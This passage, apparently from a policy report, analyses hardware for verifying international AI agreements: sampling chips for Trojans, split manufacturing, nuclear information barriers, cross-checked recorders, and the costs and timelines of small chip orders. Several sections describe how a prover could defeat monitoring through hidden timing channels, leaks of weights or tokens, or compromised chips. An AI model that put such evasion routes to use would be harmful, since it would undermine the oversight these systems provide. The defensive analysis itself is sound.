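Suppose somebody has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch. Inspectors pick *n* chips at random, destroy them to examine them, and recognise every altered one. All *n* chips are clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the inspectors find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires about 300 chips, the figure given earlier.

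Inspectors can destroy somewhat fewer chips when the batch is small, because each clean chip they remove makes the next one slightly more likely to be altered. The table gives the number they must destroy for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Share altered | Very large batch | Batch of 4,000 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 288 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,108 | 950 |

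The number of chips inspectors must destroy shrinks much more slowly than the batch. A buyer who wants to guard against alteration of 1% of the chips and still have 1,000 left would therefore have to order about 1,270. If only one chip in 1,000 is altered, sampling is impractical because inspectors would have to destroy nearly the whole batch.

A change in the masks affects every chip, so one good teardown could be enough to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors check a few randomly chosen chips against the design.

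A foundry would also find it hard to alter just 1% of a small order. It normally uses the same masks for a whole wafer, so a second, malicious set would affect at least one wafer's worth of chips. A wafer holds 640 small chips, which is most of a batch of 1,000, so three teardowns would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. For 1,000 large accelerators, at 65 to a wafer, the same chance would require 44 teardowns. The bigger samples in the table are necessary only if somebody could slip in altered chips individually after the wafer is cut up. Guarding the chips during packaging could therefore save a buyer from destroying a couple of hundred of them.

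All these figures assume perfect imaging. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, as with the replaced cells at 28 nanometres in 2023, they need 598 samples instead of 299. More samples help if the misses are random, as when dust covers the altered spot, but not if the altered cell looks so much like the original that it would fool inspectors every time.

Inspecting a sample of chips can't prove that the rest are clean. It mainly deters attackers by giving them a good chance of getting caught. Flashbots points out that after a teardown, nothing proves which chip the pictures show, so a dishonest inspector could frame the manufacturer, and a guilty manufacturer could claim to have been framed. A microscope that signs its pictures might solve this, but both sides would have to trust the microscope.

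### Splitting the work between two fabs

Split manufacturing tries to prevent tampering instead of detecting it. An advanced but untrusted fab makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, then ships the wafers to a trusted facility that adds the upper layers. The untrusted fab never sees the complete circuit, so it doesn't know what to copy or where to put a Trojan. The upper wiring is coarser, so the trusted facility can use older equipment.

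The untrusted fab can guess where some of the missing wires go, because design software usually puts connected cells close together to save space and time. Designers can hide more of the wiring by moving it into the upper layers, but those layers have little room, so the chip has to grow.

In a variant that splits the transistors too, each fab makes a complete chip, and a trusted facility bonds the two face to face. The sensitive parts go on the trusted fab's chip, so the untrusted fab never handles them. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Best of Both Worlds*, tried this on paper with a trusted 180-nanometre fab and an untrusted 45-nanometre one. They found that moving more than about 8% of the gates (the basic logic circuits) to the trusted fab was ineffective.

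The sizes of the two chips set the limit. A gate took up about 12 times as much area at 180 nanometres as at 45, and stacked chips usually have to be the same size. If a fraction *x* of the gates moves to the older chip, the sizes match when 12*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* is one thirteenth, or about 8%. Beyond that, the older chip is bigger and space on the newer one is wasted. The gap in gate area between an old trusted fab and a leading-edge node is much wider. If it were 100 to 1, the trusted fab could make only about 1% of the gates.

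A trusted fab can do more when its process node is closer to the untrusted fab's. In *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) took a test design from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and moved its satellite-navigation block, about 16% of the design, to a trusted 90-nanometre fab. The split design used 63% more area and 30% more power than one made entirely at 45 nanometres, and was 15% slower. But it used 76% less area and 62% less power than one made entirely at 90 nanometres. That could be a worthwhile compromise for a government whose only trusted fab is old.

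Split manufacturing relies on hiding the design from the fab, so it is not well suited to chips whose designs are public. The 2019 paper considers a fab that already knows the full circuit. In its scheme, untrusted fabs make both chips and a trusted facility scrambles the connections between them, so the fabs can't tell which of many similar parts to attack. In one test circuit, the attacker had a 0.25% chance of hitting the right target. These results come from computer layouts at 45 nanometres, and the scheme still depends on one trusted facility.

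## Can rival states trust the same chip?

Rival states are unlikely to trust the same AI accelerator, at least with any method known today. They might trust a much simpler chip, although three decades of work on nuclear disarmament have not produced a device that satisfies both sides.

The prover worries that the chip will leak secrets, such as the weights of a model or the contents of military files, while the verifier worries that it will report compliance whatever the prover does. The verifier can't rely on reports from a chip the prover made, and a chip the verifier made might spy on the prover's data centre. Buying from a third country helps only if each side believes that the other hasn't already compromised the manufacturer.

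### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear arms control faces the same problem. Under some possible treaties, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector can do this, but the full measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore worked since the late 1980s on information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show only a pass or a fail.

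*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews efforts to build radiation-measuring devices that both sides of a warhead inspection can trust. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device reveals only the inspection result, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch. A Princeton professor quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can make one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to".

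Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a recording from a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Templates work with simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but the template is secret and somebody has to store it.

US laboratories built several prototypes. One, built for an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers to measure six attributes. A successor ran a version of Windows XP. In 2007, the UK and Norway began a joint project, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their second prototype used an 8-bit microcontroller to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and they published its circuit diagrams and software.

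Joint design lets both sides look for hidden functions in the plans, but it doesn't show that the finished device matches them. Inspectors would like to take the device apart after using it to check, but by then it has handled secret data, and the host won't want to hand it over.

Random selection is one way to address this problem. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspectors randomly pick one to measure the warhead and five others to take home. If the host has altered one device, there is a one in ten chance that the inspectors will use it on the warhead and an even chance that they will take it home. Altering more devices lowers the host's chance of cheating undetected. But these odds assume that the inspectors would recognise an altered device when they opened it, which is realistic only if the chips inside are simple.

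Kütt and Glaser conclude that no barrier has ever satisfied both host and inspector, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Designers repeatedly said they valued simplicity but used commercial processors with proprietary parts.

### An inspection device from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser's own solution was to use a processor too old and too simple to hide much. The 6502, which ran the Apple IIe home computer, has 4,237 transistors. An H100 has about 19 million times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors. A chip this slow leaves little room for hidden software, and it is hard to believe that anybody in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an arms-control device that nobody had yet imagined. (The argument from age works only for old chips. A company still makes the 6502 today.)

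The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, *M*ᵢ, with the template's count, *T*ᵢ:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

A small χ² means that the object closely matches the template, and the device passes any object whose χ² is below an agreed threshold. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The device clearly distinguished the two. At the count rates Kütt and Glaser expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

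The prototype was tested only on weak laboratory sources. In 2017, Glaser and others had recorded a 12-number template from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, so the measurement itself seems to work on more realistic material. But the 12 numbers from a warhead would be highly sensitive.

The bigger gap is in the hardware. Kütt and Glaser left how to confirm that a particular 6502 is genuine for future work, and suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. The old processor also relied on two new circuit cards, one of which carried a chip that turned the detector's pulses into numbers. Both sides would have to trust that chip too, because a hidden switch in it could make it send the 6502 false data.

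Some designs for AI verification need their most trusted chip to do little more than compare two short strings of numbers. A 6502 could do that, though it could never rerun a language model.

### The argument against shared accelerators

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends in the working draft on low-trust verification that researchers strongly de-prioritise work on AI accelerators and general-purpose processors meant for two rivals to trust. The recommendation is based partly on the nuclear record, where researchers failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. It is very hard to prove that a chip contains no Trojan, because attackers can be inventive, for example by changing the chip's dopants.

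Data enters a network recorder as light in an optical fibre, and the part that turns the light into bits contains a sophisticated processor of its own, which would also have to be secured. National security agencies need years and expensive facilities to secure the supply of such parts for their own use. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months of an agreement, using parts already on sale.

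Cankaya also argues that verification doesn't need perfect security, because a state that cheats while staying in an agreement has to avoid getting caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is 20 times the gain, any chance of detection above 5% is enough. Several imperfect checks could therefore substitute for one perfect chip. But Cankaya concedes that a state could rehearse its attack in secret on a replica and use only methods that had worked reliably.

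### How the cross-checks work

In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on information-processing chips that its own country has made and assembled. Simple optical parts control what each chip can receive and send, and these are the only parts that both sides need to inspect. The most important is the splitter, which copies a signal from one fibre into two. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no logic. Data diodes let light through in one direction only, and enclosures stop signals from bypassing the monitored cables.

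The verifier's network recorder sits in the prover's data centre and sends out hashes of the traffic. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the recorder sends. The prover has the same traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the recorder sent nothing else.

The recorder could still hide a message in the timing or modulation of its light, so the prover runs a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on in batches or at random times. The verifier then needs to know that the gateway hasn't changed the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the recorder, which compares the copy with what it sent.

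Rerunning sampled work follows the same principle. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster inside the prover's data centre. All three receive the same inputs and run their own checks, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree. One dishonest cluster can block a result but can't forge one. It can also leak one bit each time it chooses whether to disagree, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate before investigating.

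Using a small chip to check a larger one has some precedent. In TrustGuard, a system Cankaya cites, a simple checker sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world and releases the processor's output only after verifying it. A prototype of the checker, built on an FPGA, took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness looks practical.

### What the cross-checks take for granted

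This system replaces trust in chips with trust in guards, cameras and walls. Inspectors have to know who enters the data centre and what they touch, and sensors have to detect radio and acoustic signals. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold hidden signals from the prover's servers below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, at 16 bits per token, so a prover could still smuggle out a small volume of answers from a forbidden model.

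Leaks in the other direction are more dangerous. The verifier's programmable devices handle the prover's weights and customer data in the room where the clusters rerun work, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Still, Cankaya lists how to install the devices securely, and even how to power them, as open questions. The best filters for stopping leaks through power lines are low-volume products that workers assemble and test mostly by hand.

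The clusters also have to match the original computation bit for bit, so the prover must record the hardware, software, weights, batch size and how it divided the work between chips. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is running. With this record, the clusters could reproduce the accelerator's rounding errors in software, without needing the same accelerator. Cankaya has demonstrated this on one small language model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

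Cankaya's method might be slow. A specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that emulating an AI chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya's method should need less because it reproduces only the order of the arithmetic, not the whole chip, and random sampling keeps the number of checks to a few thousand.

Network traffic is harder to reproduce than arithmetic, because operating systems divide the same data into packets differently each time. The prover would have to store all the traffic or use special networking software that always produces the same packets.

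Each side needs a trustworthy chip of its own. The United States and China could probably each make a simple controller at home, but many smaller states could not and would have to use an ally's. FPGAs don't entirely solve this problem. An FPGA designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese foundry fails Cankaya's test for the United States as well as for China.

The chips must also differ enough that one flaw doesn't affect them all. An earlier, similar design called for varied processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single FPGA.

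The ordinary accelerators that do the heavy computation might be a weak point too. The controller withholds the prover's claimed answer from them, but the prover supplies their inputs. If the prover had tampered with the verifier's accelerators, it might be able to hide that answer in the inputs. The verifier would be safer using accelerators that the prover had no part in making, or slower emulation on its own processors.

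### The case for chips that both sides trust

According to Baker and colleagues, verification features inside the accelerator could directly record what code and data the chip used. Every other technical method has to infer this from outside, which leaves room for error and evasion.

Baker and colleagues nevertheless say that such features have severe, unsolved security problems. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Companies also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security.

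The remedy Baker and colleagues outline is to disclose the relevant parts of the design, confirm that the chip matches them, test the design for weaknesses and fix any that turn up. Inspectors could scan faster by stripping many copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer. They could also save time by scanning only the chip's security module, but they would then have to show that the module controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy, which would bring back some of the work they had hoped to avoid.

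Harack and colleagues are also doubtful about new features in accelerators. They point out that sampling does little good if a single altered chip could expose the secrets of a whole group. They prefer separate devices, which the two sides could make together in an older fab and might deploy after as little as several months of focused work. Joint production on a leading node is still an open problem.

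FlexHEG is likewise meant to avoid relying on trust in the accelerator, but both sides would still need to trust the small guarantee processor beside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor's logic could also run on an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. The owner can load different versions of the same logic, so a malicious fab can't predict what each part of the chip will do.

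Their third suggestion, which is close to Cankaya's, is that several manufacturers each supply a guarantee processor and the processors check one another's results. Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of using two or three independently made recorders that neither side fully trusts. All these researchers doubt that rivals could soon share a new, trusted accelerator, and they differ mainly over whether rivals could share a small, simple chip.

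Whether rival states can trust the same chip may depend on what the chip is allowed to do. Cankaya's system detects violations after they happen, whereas flexHEG could also block forbidden work, and could keep doing so after a state had left the agreement. The ability to block work makes a compromised chip more dangerous, because a rival might use it to shut down a country's accelerators.

How the chips should settle disagreements also depends on whether the system can enforce rules or only report. Petrie and Aarne propose that two out of three guarantee processors could decide, so that one faulty or malicious chip can't stop the work, but two colluding suppliers could then overrule the third. Cankaya requires all the clusters to agree, which prevents this but lets any one of them block a result. Blocking a report for a few days is tolerable and would prompt an investigation, but blocking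 a million accelerators would be very expensive. A system that can enforce rules therefore has a greater need for majority voting and for a third supplier that both rivals trust.

### What factories would have to make

| Design | Product | Who must trust each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Verification features inside accelerators | Accelerators on a leading node, for the whole fleet | Both sides |
| A shared guarantee processor or recorder | One simple chip on an older node, or an FPGA | Both sides |
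| Cross-checked devices | Two or three different simple chips or FPGAs, from separate suppliers | One side |

The first design would build the new features into ordinary commercial chips, so the production run would not be small. The foundry would have to open its most secret processes to a rival state's inspectors, and the maker would have to satisfy those inspectors again with each new generation of accelerator.

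A simple chip shared by rival states doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing process, but it still needs a fab that admits inspectors from both sides. If the states trusted one design, they could order all the chips together and pay for the design and masks once.

Governments that use cross-checking do not need to inspect chips jointly. Each could use a fab it already trusts, with the clearances and secrecy described earlier, and buy ordinary accelerators for rerunning work. But cross-checking splits the order among suppliers. If a fleet of a million accelerators needed 4,000 recorders, each containing one chip from each of three suppliers, every supplier would make 4,000 chips. At 640 small chips per wafer, each supplier would need fewer than seven wafers but would have to pay for its own design and masks unless it used FPGAs.

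## What does a small order cost in money and time?

A run of a few thousand new AI accelerators would probably cost several hundred million dollars, nearly all of it for design, and take at least two years. A run of simple chips on an older node might cost a tenth as much. Programmable chips are cheaper still at these quantities, because someone else has already paid for the design.

The cost of each working chip is roughly

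cost per chip = *F*/*N* + *W*/*k* + *R*

where *F* is the fixed cost of the design, *N* is the number of chips in the order, *W* is the price of a wafer and *k* is the number of working chips on each wafer. *R* covers memory, packaging, testing and security for each chip. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on building specialised chips from reusable parts, uses the same basic formula. It counts masks, design software, licences for circuit blocks, prototypes of the package and the adaptation of software as fixed costs. The buyer pays for all of these before mass production starts, whether it wants a thousand chips or a million.

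### What a design costs

Estimates of *F* for an advanced chip run from $35 million to $1 billion. The lowest comes from *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), an academic study of a 7-nanometre accelerator for language models, and includes masks, licences, server design and labour. The Council for Science and Technology estimates $50–100 million. Figures from industry are much higher. *Anthropic may develop its own AI chips* (Gülen, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate of around half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* cites another Reuters report that a single version could cost up to $500 million, and that supporting software and hardware could double that. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives $1 billion as the upper end for consumer electronics.

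Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. The consultancy IBS estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for $314 million of that and verification (checking the design before manufacture) for $154 million. A chip that only reruns other people's computations needs less software than a commercial product, though it probably needs more verification.

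IBS's estimates may also be too high. In 2018 it estimated the cost of a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What will that chip cost* argues that if this were true, only two or three such chips would be in production. Costs also fall as a node ages. The electronics site ALLPCB reports that estimates for a 28-nanometre design have fallen from about $85 million to $51 million. ALLPCB is a weak source, but it gives a usable figure for an older node.

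Masks and wafers are easier to price. *Generative AI and custom silicon*, by the consultancy HCLTech, says a 3-nanometre mask set can cost more than $20 million. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips that each run one language model, assumes $2–3 million for a mask set at 28 nanometres. The wafer prices below come from that proposal and from the research group Epoch AI.

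| Input | Leading node | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About $500 million | About $51 million |
| Mask set | Over $20 million (3 nm) | $2–3 million |
| Wafer | About $20,000 (3 nm) | About $4,500 |

Wafers are getting more expensive, but this hardly matters for a small order. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) gives a price of $30,000 a wafer at 2 nanometres and up to $45,000 at the next node. In November 2026, chip designers expected to pay foundries 10% to more than 20% extra in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

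### Two worked examples

An order of 10,000 accelerators, each with one H100-sized chip, would need about 250 wafers. About 65 chips of that size fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that 60% of them will work, which leaves about 40. At $20,000 each, the wafers would cost $5 million, or $500 a chip. A 20% rise in the wafer price would add $1 million to the order.

Epoch AI estimates that the components of Nvidia's H200, a similar accelerator with one large piece of silicon, cost $3,480. If manufacturing costs $3,500 a chip and the fixed cost, including masks, is $500 million, the totals are as follows.

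| Chips ordered | Wafers | Fixed cost per chip | Manufacturing per chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | $500,000 | $3,500 | $503,500 |
| 10,000 | 250 | $50,000 | $3,500 | $53,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $8,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | $500 | $3,500 | $4,000 |

The wafers make up less than 1% of the bill for 10,000 chips. A small customer would surely pay more than Nvidia does for manufacturing, but even if it paid double, the cost per chip would rise only from $53,500 to $57,000. The estimate of *F* matters far more. With *Chiplet Cloud*'s estimate of $35 million, each chip would cost $7,000.

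The fixed cost *F* equals the manufacturing cost when *N* = *F* / $3,500, which is about 143,000 chips for a $500 million design. This fits the National Academies' judgement that even if an order grew from 10,000 to 100,000 chips, it would still be too small for a modern development cycle. They add that the DoD would struggle to design competitive chips on the newest nodes even if a modern factory made them for free.

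Security is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody appears to have published what it costs to make an accelerator under outside inspection. Destroying chips to inspect them should be affordable. The 270 extra chips in the earlier sampling example would add just under $1 million at $3,500 each, since the design is already paid for. Cleared designers and extra verification would raise *F*, so they could cost much more than the destroyed chips.

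For comparison, the B200, a newer accelerator with twice as much silicon, sells for $30,000–40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. A buyer of 10,000 special chips would pay more than that per chip, and a buyer of 1,000 would pay more than ten times the B200's price.

Companies accept such fixed costs because they expect to earn them back. *Chiplet Cloud* estimated that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year, so a custom chip would pay for its design if it were only 1.14 times as cost-effective as the GPUs. A verifier has no comparable savings, so it makes more sense to spread its costs over the fleet it monitors. If 1,000 special accelerators could check the work of a million ordinary ones, a $500 million design would add about $500 to the cost of each ordinary one.

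The second example is a network recorder. At 28 nanometres, perhaps 600 of the 640 small chips on a wafer would work. Each working chip would then cost about $7.50 in silicon, or about $20 with the $12 for packaging and testing that *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes. If the design costs $51 million, the total per chip is about $12,800 in a run of 4,000 and $71 in a run of a million. A guarantee processor could reach the larger volume.

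Cross-checking between rivals would multiply the fixed cost. Three suppliers developing separate designs would spend $153 million, or about $38,000 for each of 4,000 recorders. Each recorder would monitor 250 accelerators, so the design cost would be about $150 per accelerator. A simple recorder based on an open-source design should cost well under the $51 million per design assumed here to develop.

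### Memory and packaging

An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the main chip, and a packaging process precise enough to connect the two. Each costs more than the main chip. Epoch AI attributes $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 manufacturing cost to memory, $1,100 to packaging and $900 to the main chip. It also reports that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

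These are separate orders from suppliers with little spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) points out that companies designing their own chips depend less on Nvidia but just as much on the same few manufacturers.

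A small buyer would need very little memory or packaging capacity. If 10,000 accelerators each carried as much memory as an H200 (141 gigabytes), the memory would cost about $21 million at $15 a gigabyte. That is four times the wafer bill but less than 0.1% of the 2025 HBM market. The packaging might take 300 wafers, while TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025. The buyer still has to persuade both suppliers to allocate capacity and pay for the package design regardless of quantity.

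Small runs also give the manufacturer less practice at packaging. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away the main chip and its memory, and Epoch AI estimates this loss at around $1,000 per working B200. Failures were common early in production and later declined. An order for 10,000 chips might be finished before the packaging plant solves its problems, so a small buyer would do better with an established packaging method. Recorders and guarantee processors may be able to avoid HBM and advanced packaging.

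### Ways to cut the cost

**Shared wafers.** Several customers can put their designs on one set of masks and split the cost. In the United States, this began with MOSIS, a prototyping service that DARPA helped create. MOSIS connected universities and companies with chip factories and, according to the National Academies, grew into today's foundry industry. Foundries still offer shared runs, often called shuttles or multi-project wafers.

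Customers with small chips can share a set of masks. One exposure can print less than 900 square millimetres, which is enough for eight chips of 100 square millimetres. At 28 nanometres, each of eight customers would pay about $300,000 for masks instead of $2.5 million. Each wafer would carry only an eighth as many copies of any one chip, so 4,000 recorders would need over 50 wafers instead of seven, at an extra cost of about $200,000. The buyer would still save around $2 million, but that is only 4% of the $51 million design cost. An accelerator the size of an H100 nearly fills the exposure, leaving no room for other customers' chips.

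A customer who shares a run also has to wait for the next one, and shared runs are infrequent and inflexible. The industry site AnySilicon recommends shared runs at 28 nanometres for the first version of a stable design, and a full mask set when the schedule matters. Sharing would also make it harder to keep inspectors from seeing other customers' designs.

Buyers with similar needs can also share most of a design. Particle physicists do this for the detectors at CERN. *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (Artuso, Grace and colleagues, 2022) describes two large experiments whose sensor chips came from a joint design group and differed in only a few masks. Guarantee processors for different makes of accelerator could perhaps share most of their design in the same way.

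**FPGAs.** An FPGA's manufacturer spreads the fixed cost over many customers, so each pays only for the chips and for writing its own logic. *On-Board Vision Processing For Small UAVs* (2015) gives old figures for a design with a million logic gates. Designing the FPGA version cost $165,000, and designing the custom chip cost $5.5 million. At 5,000 units, each FPGA cost $220 and each custom chip cost $1,100, while at 500,000 units they cost $40 and $11.

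The same pattern should hold for recorders. If an FPGA-based device cost $5,000, about the figure Petrie and colleagues gave for a whole flexHEG prototype, 4,000 of them would cost $20 million. A custom chip would start to pay off at around 10,000 units. FPGAs can also be reprogrammed after installation, which would be useful while the parties are still deciding what to record. Artuso and colleagues say that physicists value this flexibility but have to keep adapting their designs to new versions of the manufacturers' tools.

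An FPGA is less efficient than a custom chip. Logic built from its basic elements takes up about 40 times as much area, though the FPGA's ready-made multipliers and memories reduce the gap. This inefficiency is probably acceptable in a recorder, but it is too great for an accelerator.

**Older nodes.** Moving from 3 to 28 nanometres cuts the cost of design, masks and wafers by a factor of nearly ten or more, but the chips are slower and use more power. The National Academies note that older nodes have often been the most economical choice for low-volume products, and that this led to new investment in old equipment after 2014. Capacity is tightening because AI demand is pushing other products out of older fabs, and TrendForce's *Mature Node Repricing* (2026) forecasts that the resulting price rises may last through 2027. The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent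 in 2027* reports increases of up to 10% at 28 nanometres, which would add up to about $3,000 to the price of seven wafers.

**Chiplets.** A designer can divide a large chip into smaller pieces, called chiplets, and join them in one package, so that a defect ruins less silicon. If 60% of 800-square-millimetre chips work, a simple model of random defects implies that 88% of chips a quarter of that size would. The silicon for each accelerator would cost about a third less, saving $1.6 million on 10,000 accelerators. But if the pieces differ, each needs its own masks, which cost $20 million or more. *CATCH* (2025), which describes a tool for estimating the cost of such systems, also concludes that in small runs, chiplets of different designs pay off only if other products can reuse them.

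Chiplets would help most if the buyer could purchase nearly everything ready-made and design only one small, trusted piece, because design is the main expense. However, each ready-made chiplet is another company's chip, which could contain a Trojan, and joining the pieces requires scarce packaging capacity.

**Adapting a commercial design.** A company that already sells accelerators has paid for the software and most of the verification. If it added a security feature to its next product, it could spread the cost over millions of chips. A special version for one buyer would be more expensive, because it needs at least some new masks and another round of verification, but it would still be much cheaper than starting again. However, inspectors would have to examine a huge, secret design built for speed.

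**AI design tools.** Software and verification make up about 65% of the IBS estimate, and AI tools might do much of this work. If they halved the cost of both, the total would fall by about a third. Semiconductor Engineering reports that nearly all the big makers of chip design software are investing heavily in AI, particularly for finding software faults. Published costs don't show a large saving yet, even though the half-billion-dollar estimate is as recent as April 2026. AI tools also can't make masks cheaper or speed up a fab. A rival would also want proof that the tool had not added anything hidden to the design, which makes independent checking more important.

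### How long a small order takes

Manufacturing takes less time than the rest of the process. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make an accelerator's main chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before it ships. A small order goes through the same steps as a large one, so it doesn't finish much sooner, and it may wait longer for a production slot.

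Design takes longer and is harder to predict. Artuso and colleagues describe how several chips for CERN's detectors fell behind schedule because the chips had become far more complicated while some design teams had stayed the same size. Redesigning a chip that fails can take up to a year. Laboratories struggle to hire chip designers because industry pays more, and a small verification project would compete for the same people.

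In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years. New accelerators with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace most accelerators already in use. They estimate that a simple add-on that only proves where a chip is would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. An add-on is faster because its processor can be slow and simple and it doesn't have to wait for new accelerators, but someone has to find the existing accelerators and get physical access to them.

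Replacing the existing stock takes more than one of the two to five years. A project that needs only 1,000 special accelerators for rerunning work can skip that step. It might save as much time again by adapting a commercial design, though it would have to allow time for inspection.

### Would new chips arrive too late?

Some people think that security features built into the accelerator would arrive too late to matter if AI advances quickly. Petrie and Aarne chose a 2027 target for flexHEG because companies are building huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and developers may keep using that hardware well into the 2030s. Features that miss this period of construction would be absent from many of the machines that matter. A two-to-five-year project starting in December 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2031, while add-ons could arrive between late 2027 and late 2029.

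*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that this objection may turn out to be right. It still recommends starting, partly because better hardware security would help protect AI models from theft anyway, and partly because a less secure version could support regulation within one country. Both benefits come mainly from features in ordinary commercial accelerators, so they are a weaker reason for making a small run of special ones.

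The strength of the objection depends on which chip is late. Features inside accelerators can't verify much until most of the fleet has them, so a two-year delay could leave millions of machines uncovered. Recorders and trusted controllers can be added to existing data centres. Governments could install FPGA versions first and replace them later with custom chips if they needed a faster device or one that was easier to inspect. A late accelerator for classified work would still be useful, since the government could run commercial ones in a guarded building until it arrived.

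## Will commercial chip makers take small, demanding orders?

Commercial chip makers would probably accept a small order for a simple security chip. They would probably turn down an order for a new accelerator if foreign inspectors had to watch them make it, unless a government paid far more than the wafers are worth. The order would use very little of a big foundry's capacity, but it would create extra work and put the foundry's secrets at risk. The busiest foundries have the least reason to accept that work or risk.

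### How a foundry judges an order

Suppose a customer orders *n* wafers at a price *p*, and each costs the foundry *c* to make. The order also costs the foundry *E* in engineering time, *H* in special handling and *L* in expected losses from disclosing its process secrets. The foundry charges a special fee, *S*, on top of the wafer price. If the fab is full, it also has to turn away *n* wafers for another customer, each of which would have earned a profit *g*. The order is worth taking if

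*n*(*p* − *c*) + *S* − *E* − *H* − *L* > *ng*

If a full fab charges everyone the same price, *p* − *c* equals *g*, and the condition becomes *S* > *E* + *H* + *L*. The fee has to cover all the extra costs, because the foundry would have earned the same profit by selling the wafers to other customers. At a fab with spare capacity, *g* is zero, so the profit on the wafers helps to cover the extra costs.

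A small order doesn't earn a chip maker much profit. The 250 wafers for 10,000 accelerators would bring in only $5 million. If $3 million of that were profit, twelve engineers costing $250,000 each would use it up in a year. The order would give them a lot of work, because they would have to help the customer fit the design to the process and explain every adjustment to the inspectors.

Special handling could cost more. A production line that starts 30,000 wafers a month handles about 41 an hour. If inspectors stopped it for six hours, the foundry would lose about 250 wafers of output, as much as the whole order, though it might catch up later if its busiest machines had kept running. Escorting visitors around a running line would be much cheaper.

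The cost of disclosure is the hardest to estimate. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month. At $20,000 a wafer, that would bring in about $40 billion a year. Suppose a leak helped a competitor take a tenth of one year's sales. If inspection raised the chance of such a leak by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $4 million, more than the profit on the order. These inputs are guesses, but the chip maker would be risking sales from the whole process for the profit on one order.

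### A customer with 1% of the market

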